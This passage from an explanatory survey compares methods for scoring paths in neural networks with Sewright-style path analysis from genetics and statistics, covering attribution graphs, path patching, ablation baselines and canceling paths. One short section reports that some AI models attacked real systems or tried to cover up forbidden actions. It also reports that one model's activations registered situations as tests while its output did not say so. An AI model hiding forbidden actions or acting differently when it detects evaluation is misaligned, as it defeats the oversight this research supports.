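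Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the graphs as a source of hypotheses, which they test by intervening on the underlying model. They acknowledge several reasons why a strong path might mislead. The transcoder may reach the right output by a different mechanism from the model's. It can also shorten paths. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders that each imitate a single layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. If the model amplifies the signal step by step, the shorter graph omits those steps.

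The graphs show only active features, so they leave out any feature that mattered because it was suppressed. Sometimes error nodes also obscure the path. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

### Scoring paths in the network itself

Researchers had been scoring paths without a replacement model for several years before this. In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) introduced an early method for LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a memory forward. They studied how such a model chooses the correct verb form in a sentence like "The keys near the door are". Their method divides the subject's influence on the verb among paths through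 the network's neurons and through its gates, which control what the memory keeps.

The calculation uses the chain rule of calculus. Each step has a slope, the rate at which a unit's output changes with its input, and a path's influence is the product of the slopes along it. This is the closest counterpart to Wright's method, because the scores have signs and add up to the total slope. The slopes are calculated at the network's actual activations and describe only the effect of a tiny change to the input, so a path's score may not predict what happens when a different word replaces the subject. Members of the same group later extended the idea to transformers, using "influence patterns" to score sets of paths that pass through chosen nodes.

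Path patching makes the larger change directly. Wang and colleagues had used it to measure how one attention head in GPT-2 small affects another. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths. The difficulty is that paths share components, so changing a component normally affects all the paths through it. Their solution is to copy the shared components until each path has its own copy of the input. In a network with two layers, f<sub>0</sub> and f<sub>1</sub>, and a bypass around each, the input x appears four times, once for each path:

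output = f<sub>1</sub>(f<sub>0</sub>(x) + x) + f<sub>0</sub>(x) + x

To change only the path through both layers, we replace the x inside f<sub>0</sub> inside f<sub>1</sub> with its value from another prompt and leave the other three x's unchanged. If f<sub>0</sub> doubles its input and f<sub>1</sub> triples it, the output for x = 1 is 12. Changing that one x to 0 lowers the output by 6, which is the product of the two coefficients. Path patching therefore reproduces path strength in a linear network. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that, in any network, it gives a deterministic version of the path-specific effect defined by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

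They use the technique mainly to test claims that a certain set of paths is responsible for a behaviour. They keep the original prompt on those paths, switch all the others to a different prompt, and measure how far the output moves. They then compare this with the movement when every path switches:

proportion explained = 1 − (average change with the chosen paths kept) ÷ (average change with no paths kept)

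Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model with this ability predicts "athan". According to the standard account, an early head records which token came before each token, and a later induction head uses this record to find what followed the previous "N". The test covered two induction heads in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. The paths in the standard account explained only 28.2% of what those heads contributed.

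Adding paths through which other early heads pass on the current token raised the figure to 48.6%, and letting the heads use slightly longer sequences raised it to 55.2%. The researchers then noticed that one of the induction heads also tends to repeat earlier tokens regardless of what preceded them. Adding paths for this "parroting" raised the figure to 73.5%. The well-known path contributed to the effect, but most of the effect depended on paths that the standard account leaves out.

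A high proportion explained doesn't mean the omitted paths are weak. In the X and Y example, with 0 as the alternative value of X, keeping only the direct path and the path through M1 gives 0.50, which explains 82% of the 0.608. Adding the path through M2, which has a strength of 0.30, gives 0.80 and lowers the proportion explained to 68%. The omitted paths had largely offset each other, so including only one makes the explanation worse. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state that their method treats sets of paths that roughly cancel as unimportant, and that the paths may cancel only on the inputs they tested. They also warn that a set of paths may be sufficient without being complete. For example, if many identical components decide an output by majority vote, any majority of them will explain it perfectly.

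The choice of the other prompt matters too. GPT-2 small usually continues "The organization estimates that 50-" with a second number. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave the model's head 5.6 the activity it would have had with a different first number, the probability of a numerical continuation stayed at about 88%. When they instead added random noise to the first number as that head received it, the probability fell to 82.5%. They suggest that the head helps the model recognise that the token is a number, a role that swapping one number for another would not reveal.

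*The Same But Different* (2024) described path patching as the most standard and widely accepted technique in the field. It added that path patching only identifies important heads, so researchers need other evidence to say what those heads do.

### Searching for whole paths

Much of the later work automated the search. Automated circuit discovery (ACDC, 2023) works backwards through a network, replaces the signal on one edge at a time, and removes the edges that make little difference. Attribution patching then replaced most of these runs with an estimate from slopes, which takes much less compute. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, object that both methods score edges rather than paths. If an experimenter changes the edge from one MLP to the next and lets the rest of the network respond, the result includes the effects of every path that continues from that edge.

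Isolating path effects (IPE) changes the signal along one complete path. Suppose the path runs from component a through b and c to the logits. IPE removes a's output from b's input, leaves b's other inputs unchanged, and recomputes b. The path carries the resulting change in b's output. IPE adds only this change to c's input, recomputes c, and passes the change in c's output on to the logits. The path's score is the resulting drop in the correct token's logit. A second version replaces a's output in b's input with a's output on another prompt, instead of removing it.

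There are too many paths to try them all, so the search starts at the logits and extends a path backwards only if its score so far is above a threshold. This assumes that a complete path contributes no more than its last part. The assumption fails in the X and Y example. Removing M2's contribution lowers Y by only 0.108, so a search with a threshold of 0.2 would discard M2 and miss the path from X through M2, which has a strength of 0.30.

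Brunello and colleagues tested IPE on the task with Mary and John. With a low threshold, it recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the circuit Wang and colleagues found by hand, but only 47.6% of the edges. They also entered it in a public benchmark that scores edges, so they gave each edge the sum of its paths' scores. On one of the benchmark's measures, where higher is better, the version with another prompt scored 2.24 for GPT-2 small, close to the best result of 2.30. For Qwen-2.5, a more recent model with many more layers, it scored 0.35, against 1.63 for the best method and 0.28 for a random choice. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search covered too few paths. A later section covers Complete Path Contribution, Liu and colleagues' method, which also scores whole paths.

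*Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a very different kind of score, intended to find the paths that serve one general skill, such as induction, and exclude those that are active for other reasons. It first splits each layer of GPT-2 small into 29 parts whose outputs add up to the layer's output. An MLP isn't linear, so its response to two inputs together differs from the sum of its responses to each alone. The method puts this difference into separate "compensation" terms. These terms make the sum exact by definition, but they belong to no path because the paths run only through the other parts.

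Next, ACDC prunes the network on small batches of text. It does this for each original text and for two altered versions, one that keeps only the background context and one that keeps only the last token. For example, GPT-2 small continues "Generate a question with a" with "question". It may do so partly by induction, partly because of the general context, and partly because "question" often follows "a". A path's score is the share of samples in which it survives pruning for the original text but for neither altered version.

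A path can therefore score highly by being reliably present, even if its effect is small each time. To test whether the high-scoring paths matter, Chen and colleagues deleted between 325 and 622 of them for each skill from the pruned networks. The networks then produced the original token for almost none of the samples, while deleting 500 random paths did much less damage. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the skill paths alone can reproduce the output, since it also depends on the background and the last token.

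These methods can all list strong paths, but their scores measure different things. The table gives the score each method would assign to the path X → M2 → Y, again with 0 as the alternative value of X.

| Method | What stays fixed | What changes | Resulting number | X → M2 → Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph pruning | Attention patterns, normalisation, errors | Nothing, since the scores come from a single run | Unsigned share of influence on the output | 11% |
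| Influence paths | All activations | The input, by a tiny amount, along one path | Signed product of slopes | 0.30 |
| Path patching | The prompt on the chosen paths | The prompt on all other paths | Proportion explained | 49% |
| IPE | Everything that arrives from outside the path | The signal along the path | Change in the output | 0.30 |
| Skill paths | The pruning procedure | The text | Share of samples in which the path survives only for the original | Needs many samples |

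### Current use

Attribution graphs are the newest of these tools to have reached commercial models. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), published alongside *Circuit Tracing*, uses them to investigate Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its nine case studies cover behaviours such as planning, refusals and hallucination. Work on connections between features continued in 2026, when *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* pruned a graph of features and Anthropic's May *Circuits Updates* reported early results suggesting that a feature's downstream connections predict whether changing it will steer the model's behaviour.

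Two leading teams have nevertheless moved away from trying to map networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact. It now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

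Lindsey's reasons are largely practical. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may become a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. Some models have also attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

Anthropic now often approaches that question by translating a model's activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they used this method to find cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Such a description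 can be more useful to an investigator than a graph with hundreds of nodes, but it covers the model's state at only one point and does not show which path led there.

Cammarata is more optimistic about tracing mechanisms. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the AI company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for polysemantic neurons. He reports that in an image network with some ordinary improvements to its architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. He presents this as a working hypothesis and extends it to language models. If he is right, researchers could trace paths through a model's own neurons without worrying about whether a transcoder uses the same mechanism as the model. They would still have to account for the neurons being nonlinear.

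## What makes one path stronger than another

The previous section's methods gave the path from X through M2 to Y scores as different as 11%, 49% and 0.30 because they measure different things. Path analysts argued for decades about a similar choice of what to measure, starting with the units.

### Standard deviations or original units

A path coefficient and a path regression describe the same arrow, and a simple formula converts one into the other:

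path coefficient = path regression × (standard deviation of the cause ÷ standard deviation of the effect)

Suppose that an extra hour of exercise a week lowers weight by 0.3 kg in two towns, and that weight has a standard deviation of 15 kg in both. Exercise varies more in the second town, where its standard deviation is 4 hours a week, compared with 1 hour in the first. The path coefficient is therefore −0.02 in the first town and −0.08 in the second. Exercise seems four times as important in the second town, although an extra hour has the same effect in both.

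Boker recounts that the statistician John Tukey proposed using original units in 1954, and that Turner and Stevens did the same in 1959. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland and two colleagues renewed the criticism of standardised coefficients in 1986. They argued that such a coefficient mixes the effect of a cause with the spread of the variables in the study, so the coefficients from two studies can differ even when the effect is the same.

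Wright replied to Turner and Stevens in *Path Coefficients and Path Regressions* (1960). He objected that they and Tukey treated the two forms as if "it is necessary to make a choice". He wanted to use both, and argued that even an analyst who only wants path regressions will find the calculations simpler in standard deviations. Suppose A and B share a cause, and one unit of it raises A by 2 and B by 3. Their covariance is then 2 × 3 × the variance of the cause. In standard deviations that variance is always 1, so the analyst only has to multiply the coefficients along the route. Standardising also gives a unit to variables that have no natural one, such as a guinea pig's heredity.

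On the main point, though, Wright had agreed with his critics long before they wrote. In 1931, when he applied the effect of the home estimated from Burks's adopted children to children living with their own parents, he noted that in theory only the path regression transfers directly. The home's path coefficient was 0.29 for the adopted children and about 0.27 for the others, because favourable heredity tends to go with a good home when children live with their own parents. This spreads their IQs out by an extra 6% or so, which makes the same effect a smaller fraction of a standard deviation.

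Changing units can reorder paths that start from different causes, such as different words in a prompt, but not paths between the same two variables. Comparisons in neural network graphs are usually between paths from different causes. Keeping the original units doesn't settle these comparisons either. The effect of exercise per minute is a sixtieth of its effect per hour, so exercise could rank higher or lower among causes depending on the unit.

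### Guinea pigs with and without genetic differences

The 42.2% that Wright attributed to heredity in 1920 was for a stock that mated at random. In a later paper, Wright and his student Herman Chase compared such a stock with an inbred strain whose members were almost identical genetically. Davey Smith (2011), in *Epidemiology, epigenetics and the 'Gloomy Prospect'*, reproduces their division of the variation in coat pattern:

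| Source of variation | Random-bred stock | Inbred strain |
|---|---|---|
| Heredity | 40% | 0% |
| Sex | 2% | 3% |
| Mother's age and other factors common to littermates | 6% | 8% |
| Factors not common to littermates | 52% | 89% |

Genes still affected the coats of the inbred animals, but the animals all had the same genes, so genes could not explain why one coat differed from another. The rest of the table fits the idea that nothing else changed. If we remove heredity from the random-bred column and scale the remaining 60% up to 100%, we get 3% for sex, 10% for the factors common to littermates and 87% for other factors, close to what Wright and Chase found in the inbred strain.

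A path regression would not have helped someone who had only the inbred animals, since nobody can estimate the effect of a cause that never varies. They would have needed animals with different genes.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin later pressed this point against people who inferred causes from heritability. *Diversity and its causes* quotes him as writing that the division depends on the "distribution of genotypes and environments in the particular population sampled". He also asked whether an analyst should use the existing distribution, a uniform one, or one that suits the researcher's interests. Anyone who averages a path's strength over a set of prompts must likewise choose which distribution of prompts to use.

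### Squared coefficients and correlated causes

The percentages in the guinea pig studies are squared path coefficients, which Wright called degrees of determination. He squared the coefficients because the variances due to uncorrelated causes add up, while their square roots, the standard deviations, do not.

Squaring path coefficients keeps them in the same order of size, but it removes their signs and increases the ratios between them. For Burks's adopted children, the home has a path coefficient of 0.29 and everything else together has 0.96, about three times as much. Squaring these gives 8% and 92% of the variance, a ratio of eleven to one.

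When causes are correlated, the squares no longer add up to one. Wright dealt with this in 1920, in an equation that Boker quotes. If A is independent of B and C, but B and C are correlated, then

a² + b² + c² + 2bc r<sub>BC</sub> = 1

The last term is the joint determination by B and C, which can't be assigned to either alone. Wright's equations for the children living with their own parents contain such a term because home and heredity are correlated at about 0.24 in his solution. The squared path coefficient for home comes to 7% of the variance and the one for heredity to 81%, which leaves 12% for the joint term.

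We could give the home all of the 12% joint term, which would raise its share to 19%, or none of it. Another of Wright's formulas multiplies each path coefficient by the correlation between cause and effect, which splits the joint term equally and gives the home 13%. All these shares are arithmetically correct. Heredity has the larger share in each case, partly because Wright assigned to it everything the home grade missed. If the two shares had been closer, how we divided the joint term could have decided which cause was stronger.

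An attribution graph has no joint terms because it adds up contributions on a single prompt. If researchers instead measure how much of the variation in an output each feature explains across a set of prompts, joint terms return whenever features tend to be active together.

### How a prompt changes the ranking

In an attribution graph, a feature's activation acts much like the standard deviation of a cause. Multiplying it by the virtual weight, which is more like a path regression, gives the edge weight. Suppose features A and B both raise the logit of the same word, with virtual weights of 0.5 and 0.2. If their activations on one prompt are 1 and 4, their edge weights are 0.5 and 0.8, and B is stronger. If their activations on another prompt are 3 and 1, the edge weights are 1.5 and 0.2, and A is stronger. If A is inactive, it doesn't appear in the graph, much as heredity disappeared from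 the inbred column.

Researchers have an advantage over Wright here because they can look up a feature's weights even if it never becomes active on their prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read these "global weights" directly, but often found them harder to interpret than the graphs for single prompts because of interference. Features share limited space in the residual stream, so some have weights between them that serve no purpose. The global weights did help explain how the model adds small numbers.

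Even the virtual weight depends partly on the prompt, because it includes routes through attention heads, whose attention patterns change between prompts. Two features may therefore be strongly connected in one prompt and unconnected in another.

The pruning algorithm also scales the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1, however small they are. This is reasonable if the graph contains all the inputs. If a total input of 0.01 is all that activates a feature, the source of that input should get full credit for the feature's effects. But the algorithm scales the inputs again after deleting the weaker nodes. Suppose a feature receives 0.1 from one node that survives and 0.03 from each of thirty nodes that don't. The surviving node's share rises from 10% to 100%, although removing it from the network would take away only a tenth of the feature's input. The completeness score reflects the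 missing inputs, but it is a single figure for the whole graph, so it doesn't show which nodes lost inputs.

### What to put in place of a component

Ablating a component means replacing its activity with something else, and the choice of replacement affects how important the component appears. Li and Janson compared six replacements in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, using the sentences about Mary and John. For each attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small, they measured how far each replacement moved the model's predictions from its normal ones.

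| Replacement | Agreement with the counterfactual ranking | Damage from the optimal constant, relative to this method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Average over the task's prompts | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Value on a random prompt from the task | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Average over sentences with other names | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual: value on the same sentence with other names | 1 | 88.9% |

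The agreement is a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The last column gives the median over components. The optimal constant is the fixed value that does the least damage across the task's prompts. Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, starting from the average.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later components need. Spoofing adds misleading information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or receives a combination of signals that didn't occur in training. Any replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt, such as zero, an average or a random draw, deletes all of the component's information about the prompt. No such replacement can do less damage on average than the best constant, so they attribute any damage beyond the best constant's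 to spoofing. By this reasoning, spoofing causes about 89% of the damage from setting a typical component to zero.

The argument is convincing if we want to know how much a component contributes to differences in output between prompts. But suppose one component adds 5 to the output on every prompt, while another adds 1 on half the prompts and subtracts 1 on the rest. Setting the first to zero changes the output by 5, and setting the second to zero changes it by 1. Setting them to their averages instead changes it by 0 and 1, which reverses the ranking. The first component doesn't vary, like heredity in the inbred guinea pigs, so it explains none of the differences. The optimal constant would therefore also give it a score of zero, even if the model could not work without it.

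The counterfactual ranking isn't the standard for the others either, because swapping only the names hides whatever a component does with the rest of the sentence. Similarly, swapping one number for another could hide part of what head 5.6 does.

Which path is strongest also depends on what researchers measure at the output. Suppose one head raises the logits of both "Mary" and "John" by 2, and another raises only that of "Mary", by 1. The first head has the larger effect on the logit of the correct name, "Mary", which is what IPE measures, but it has no effect on the difference between the two logits, which Wang and colleagues measured. A measure of how far the predictions move from normal, such as Li and Janson's, would count the negative name movers as important without showing that they make the correct answer less likely.

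The same choices affect the scores of whole circuits. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation method can greatly change how well a circuit appears to reproduce the model's behaviour. Li and Janson report that ablating with optimal constants yields smaller circuits that also reproduce the model's predictions better. Some edges in the larger circuits may therefore have been included to protect against spoofing rather than because the task required them.

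### Splitting and merging features

Suppose one path has a strength of 0.6 and runs through a single feature, while another path has a strength of 0.3. If a larger transcoder represents that feature as six near-duplicates, the first path becomes six paths of 0.1 each and the path of 0.3 becomes the strongest, just as splitting M1 made the path through M2 the strongest. Researchers choose the number of features before training. The transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku ranged from 300,000 to 30 million features.

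The result depends on how the researcher prunes. A threshold of 0.2 would delete all six paths and keep only the rival, which accounts for a third of the total of 0.9. Keeping the strongest paths until they cover 80% of the total would retain the rival and five of the six, though the rival would still rank first.

Squaring the coefficients makes the problem worse. The original cause has a standardized coefficient of 0.6, so it determines 36% of the variance. Six identical copies have coefficients of 0.1 each, and their squares are 1% each, or 6% in total. The other 30% moves into the joint terms between the copies. The rival's square is 9%, so the rival now appears stronger than all six copies combined.

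Merging the duplicates, as researchers do when they group features into supernodes, can remedy this, but it can also create paths that don't exist in the network. Suppose a group has two features, and the prompt activates only the first while only the second affects the output. The merged diagram has an arrow from the prompt to the group and another from the group to the output, so a reader would see a path that the network doesn't have.

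Wright knew of this danger, and in his 1960 reply he required that any variable in the middle of a chain, or with several effects, act like a single point. A group of features meets this requirement if its members always rise and fall in fixed proportions. It also meets it if its members respond to the same causes in different proportions but have equal effects on everything later in the network, because then only their sum matters. Features with similar descriptions don't necessarily meet it, since two features may both respond to "Copenhagen" and still send their signals to different places.

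### Many weak paths

Even if the nodes are right, the strongest path may be a small part of the total because there are so many others. For example, suppose a network has 12 layers with a bypass around each, and each layer multiplies its input by 0.2 and adds the result to the stream. A signal of 1 then grows by a factor of 1.2 at each layer and ends at 8.92. Expanding (1 + 0.2)<sup>12</sup> gives the contribution of every path.

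| Layers the path goes through | Number of paths | Strength of each | Combined strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| One | 12 | 0.2 | 2.40 |
| Two | 66 | 0.04 | 2.64 |
| Three | 220 | 0.008 | 1.76 |
| Four or more | 3,797 | 0.0016 or less | 1.12 |

The strongest path bypasses every layer. It is five times as strong as any other path but supplies only 11% of the output. The 66 paths through two layers together supply the largest share, although each is only 1/25 as strong as the direct path. Keeping only paths with more than 0.2 times the direct path's strength would leave just the direct path and remove 89% of the output.

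Real networks are less uniform, and their strength may be concentrated in fewer paths. Ameisen and colleagues report that their default pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by only 20%. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a small graph, but the figure comes from the unsigned influence scores.

The example also assumes that the contributions of all the paths have the same sign. If six of the layers multiplied by −0.2 instead, every path would keep its absolute strength, but the output would be 0.78, less than the direct path alone.

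### Matching the measure to the question

Rankings are more useful when researchers decide what they want to know before they choose a measure. Davey Smith gives an example from medicine. Smoking is a major cause of lung cancer but a poor guide to which smokers will fall ill, and he describes a woman who was still smoking at 100. Chance accounts for much of the difference between individuals, but it averages out over a population. A cause that explains little of the variation between individuals can therefore explain nearly all of a change in the number of cases. A doctor predicting one patient's future and a government trying to reduce deaths should rank the causes differently, and both rankings can be right.

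Someone investigating why a model gave a particular answer can use edge weights from that prompt. An engineer who plans to delete a head should set it to zero to measure its effect, because the deployed model will have nothing in its place. The sentence with other names is a better comparison for finding which heads carry information about the names. A researcher who wants to describe a general mechanism should check that the ranking holds over a stated set of prompts and with a different transcoder.

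## Opposing paths that cancel

The choice of measure matters most when paths with opposite signs offset one another. Suppose source S reaches an output along two paths, which contribute +5 and −4.8, and source T reaches it along one path, which contributes +1. The output is 5 − 4.8 + 1 = 1.2.

| Question | S | T |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the output's input comes from this source, ignoring signs? | 91% | 9% |
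| How much does the output fall if we remove the source? | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| How much does it fall if we weaken the source's strongest path by 10%? | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The 91% is S's unsigned influence, (5 + 4.8) ÷ 10.8, and shows where the activity reaching the output comes from. It also indicates where a small fault could do damage, since a 10% change in either of S's paths would move the output far more than a 10% change in T's. The second row shows whether each source made a difference to the output. T made five times as much difference as S, although T's path is the weakest of the three.

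We can't tell from either row what happens if we block only one of S's paths. Without the negative path the output would be 6, and without the positive one it would be −3.8. Anyone planning to edit the network would need the signed strength of each path.

The 91% also depends on where the two paths meet. If they reach the output separately, the pruning algorithm for attribution graphs gives S an influence of 91%. If they meet at an earlier node, that node has an activation of only 0.2, so it supplies 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or 17%, of the output's unsigned input. S's influence is then 17%, although removing S has the same effect in both cases. A graph pruned by influence could therefore exaggerate S in the first case and omit it in the second.

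### Mediators without a total effect

Social scientists call a variable on an indirect path a mediator. When the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, they call this inconsistent mediation, or sometimes suppression, a broader term from research on prediction.

For many years, researchers commonly looked for mediators with a procedure that Baron and Kenny published in 1986. The researcher first shows that X affects Y, then that X affects the mediator, that the mediator predicts Y with X held fixed, and that X's effect on Y shrinks when the mediator is held fixed. In the exercise example, if an hour of exercise leads to five extra snacks, the snacks fully offset the direct effect of −0.5 kg. The total effect is then zero, so the first step fails and the researcher stops before looking at snacks. MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood drew attention to this problem in 2000.

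The first step makes sense if the question is why exercise changes people's weight, because there is no change to explain. But it is a bad filter for someone designing a weight-loss programme, who could get the full 0.5 kg loss by keeping people away from the snacks.

The same mistake can happen at the last step. The "direct" effect includes every path from X that bypasses the mediator, and two of those paths could also cancel. If X's effect disappears when the mediator is held fixed, researchers may therefore wrongly conclude that the mediator explains everything.

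When paths oppose each other, the share of an effect that passes through a mediator is hard to interpret. *Self-development inquiry (SDi) scale*, which presents a psychological questionnaire, estimates the effect of emotional organisation on physical disharmony. The direct effect is +0.21, the indirect effect through a third variable is −0.07, and the total is +0.14. A common formula for the mediated share, 1 − direct ÷ total, gives −50%.

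*Traditional Approach*, a textbook chapter on mediation, advises against this formula because it is unstable when the total effect is small. With an indirect effect of 5 and a direct effect of −4.8, the mediated share is 2,500%. If the estimate of the direct effect changed slightly to −5.1, the share would be −5,000%.

Opposite signs don't prove that a real effect has been canceled. *CRP and SAA1 Haplotypes Are Associated with Both C-Reactive Protein and Serum Amyloid A Levels* examines two blood proteins, CRP and SAA, whose levels rise with inflammation. Variants of the SAA1 gene were associated with SAA levels, which in turn predicted CRP levels. The total effects of four variants on CRP were −0.002, −0.006, −0.006 and 0.054, none statistically significant. But the indirect effects through SAA were highly significant (P < 10<sup>−8</sup>), and the direct effects were about as large with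 the opposite sign. The study interprets this as suppression.

A simpler diagram can produce the same pattern. Suppose inflammation raises both proteins equally and the gene raises only SAA, so SAA = gene + inflammation and CRP = inflammation. Then CRP = SAA − gene. A regression would give a direct effect of −1 for the gene and an indirect effect of +1 through SAA, although the gene has no effect on CRP along any path. The study also found suppression in the reverse direction, with CRP levels as the mediator between a variant of the CRP gene and SAA. A common cause of both proteins would explain both results.

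Researchers who study neural networks can avoid this mistake by altering a component's activity and checking whether the output changes. They can also block the positive and negative paths separately.

### The no-cancellation assumption

Some statisticians try to infer the diagram itself from data, a task called causal discovery. The widely used PC algorithm starts by connecting every pair of variables. It deletes a connection if the two variables are uncorrelated, or become uncorrelated when it holds some of the others fixed. If two paths cancel, it may delete an arrow that really exists.

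To rule this out, statisticians make the no-cancellation assumption, which they call "faithfulness": variables are uncorrelated only where the structure of the diagram requires it. The usual defence is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. Suppose X<sub>1</sub> affects X<sub>3</sub> directly, with coefficient a<sub>13</sub>, and through X<sub>2</sub>, with coefficients a<sub>12</sub> and a<sub>23</sub>. The effects cancel only if

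a<sub>13</sub> + a<sub>12</sub>a<sub>23</sub> = 0

If we treat the three coefficients as a point in a cube, the solutions form a curved surface. A point chosen at random has zero probability of landing exactly on it.

But data are always finite, so Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, asked how often a correlation that should be visible is too close to zero to detect. Including these near-zero correlations thickens each surface into a slab. With 10,000 observations, the typical sampling error of a small correlation is about 0.01, so the slab includes correlations up to roughly that size. The diagram with three variables already has six surfaces, and larger diagrams have many more, because each pair of variables can be compared while holding different sets of other variables fixed.

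The researchers generated random diagrams with coefficients between −1 and 1. With ten variables, each connected to two others on average, about 90% of the diagrams had at least one correlation below 0.01 that the structure did not require to be zero. With a threshold of 0.001, which corresponds to about a million observations, about 70% still did.

Some of these failures come from weak arrows rather than cancellation. The formulas Uhler and colleagues derived for the minimum failure rate help separate the two causes. The table applies the formulas to ten variables and a threshold of 0.01.

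| Diagram | Minimum failure rate |
|---|---|
| Tree, with only one path between any two connected variables | 9% |
| Single ring, which allows two routes between variables | 37% |
| One variable affects eight others, which all affect a tenth | More than 99.9% |

Paths cannot cancel in a tree, so its failures come from weak arrows. Excluding weak coefficients in a further simulation helped a lot with trees, less with rings, and hardly at all with the third kind of diagram, where many combinations of paths can still cancel even when every arrow is strong.

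These rates are for the whole diagram, and the risk for any one pair of variables is much lower. In the three-variable example, with coefficients drawn evenly from −1 to 1, the total effect of X<sub>1</sub> on X<sub>3</sub> gives a correlation below 0.01 only about 1% of the time. Accidental cancellation is therefore unlikely to mislead someone who has chosen one effect to study in advance, but anyone who scans a large network for components with no effect should expect to find many whose paths cancel.

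The problem also becomes much easier if the order of the variables is known. Uhler and colleagues point out that in the three-variable example, an analyst who knows the order can test the arrow from X<sub>1</sub> to X<sub>3</sub> by holding X<sub>2</sub> fixed, which leaves only a<sub>13</sub>. The order of the layers in a neural network is always known, so cancellation doesn't prevent an analyst from finding its connections, but it can still mislead anyone who ranks the network's components by their total effects.

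### Cancellation by design

The argument from coincidence also assumes that the coefficients are like random draws, which is false in a regulated system. Cold weather cools a house directly, but it also makes the thermostat run the furnace longer, which warms the house. With a good thermostat, the indoor temperature hardly changes with the weather. The better the regulation, the more exact the cancellation, and the worse an algorithm that relies on correlations would do.

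Liu and colleagues give examples from vision. The retina emphasises edges because inhibition cancels excitation in uniform parts of an image, leaving a response only where the brightness changes. A similar cancellation lets the retina detect a moving object while the eye itself is moving. All motion causes excitation, but inhibition cancels the excitation from motion that the whole scene shares. Scientists discovered this second mechanism decades after they explained edge enhancement, although it is only two synapses further along. According to Liu and colleagues, canceling paths are hard to find because their net effect is zero.

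Training can produce similar arrangements in artificial networks. The image network InceptionV1 has a car detector that is excited by windows above and wheels below, and inhibited by the same features in the opposite positions. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers may oppose the other name movers to keep the model from being overconfident. Training doesn't always lead to cancellation, but a network that must ignore something can do so by subtracting it. We therefore can't dismiss cancellation in a trained network as an unlikely accident.

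### Complete Path Contribution

Liu and colleagues introduced Complete Path Contribution, a method for measuring how much cancellation a network contains. It compares an input, such as an image, with a baseline, such as a black screen, and divides the difference in output among all the paths. It works as follows:

1. Blend the baseline gradually into the input. The blend is α, which runs from 0 (only the baseline) to 1 (only the input).
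2. At each blend, multiply the slopes along the path.
3. Multiply the result by the rate at which the path's starting pixel changes with α.
4. Add up the results over all the blends.

In symbols, if A<sub>l</sub> is the activation of the path's unit in layer l, and L is the output layer, then the contribution is

C = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (∂A<sub>L</sub>/∂A<sub>L−1</sub>) × … × (∂A<sub>1</sub>/∂A<sub>0</sub>) × (∂A<sub>0</sub>/∂α) dα

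In a linear network the slopes never change, so C is the path strength multiplied by the change in the pixel. In a nonlinear network, the integral accounts for how the slopes change between the baseline and the input.

Liu and colleagues say that the formula is mathematically equivalent to Lu and colleagues' influence paths, and they add a way to compare different levels of detail. The products along all the paths add up to the total slope at each blend, and integrating that slope gives the total change in output. The contributions of all the paths therefore sum exactly to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline, a property called completeness.

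A neuron's contribution is the sum over the paths through it, and a layer's is the sum over its neurons. These contributions are all on the same scale, so we can compare the positive and negative totals at each level. Liu and colleagues measure cancellation by dividing the sum of the absolute contributions by the absolute net contribution. For S, this ratio is 9.8 ÷ 0.2 = 49. It would be 1 if all of S's paths had the same sign.

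A path's contribution depends on the baseline. A black baseline is used to explain the output for this image, while another image is used as the baseline to explain the difference between the two images' outputs. A path can contribute to the output without contributing to the difference, or the reverse.

#### An exclusive-or example

The smallest example in the paper is a network that computes d = a + b − ab. If a and b can each be 0 or 2, this is an exclusive-or function, because d is 2 when exactly one input is 2 and 0 otherwise. Each input reaches d both directly and through a hidden unit, c, which supplies the product ab.

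The four paths have the contributions below when both inputs are 2 and the baseline is zero. The other columns show two versions of path patching with the same baseline.

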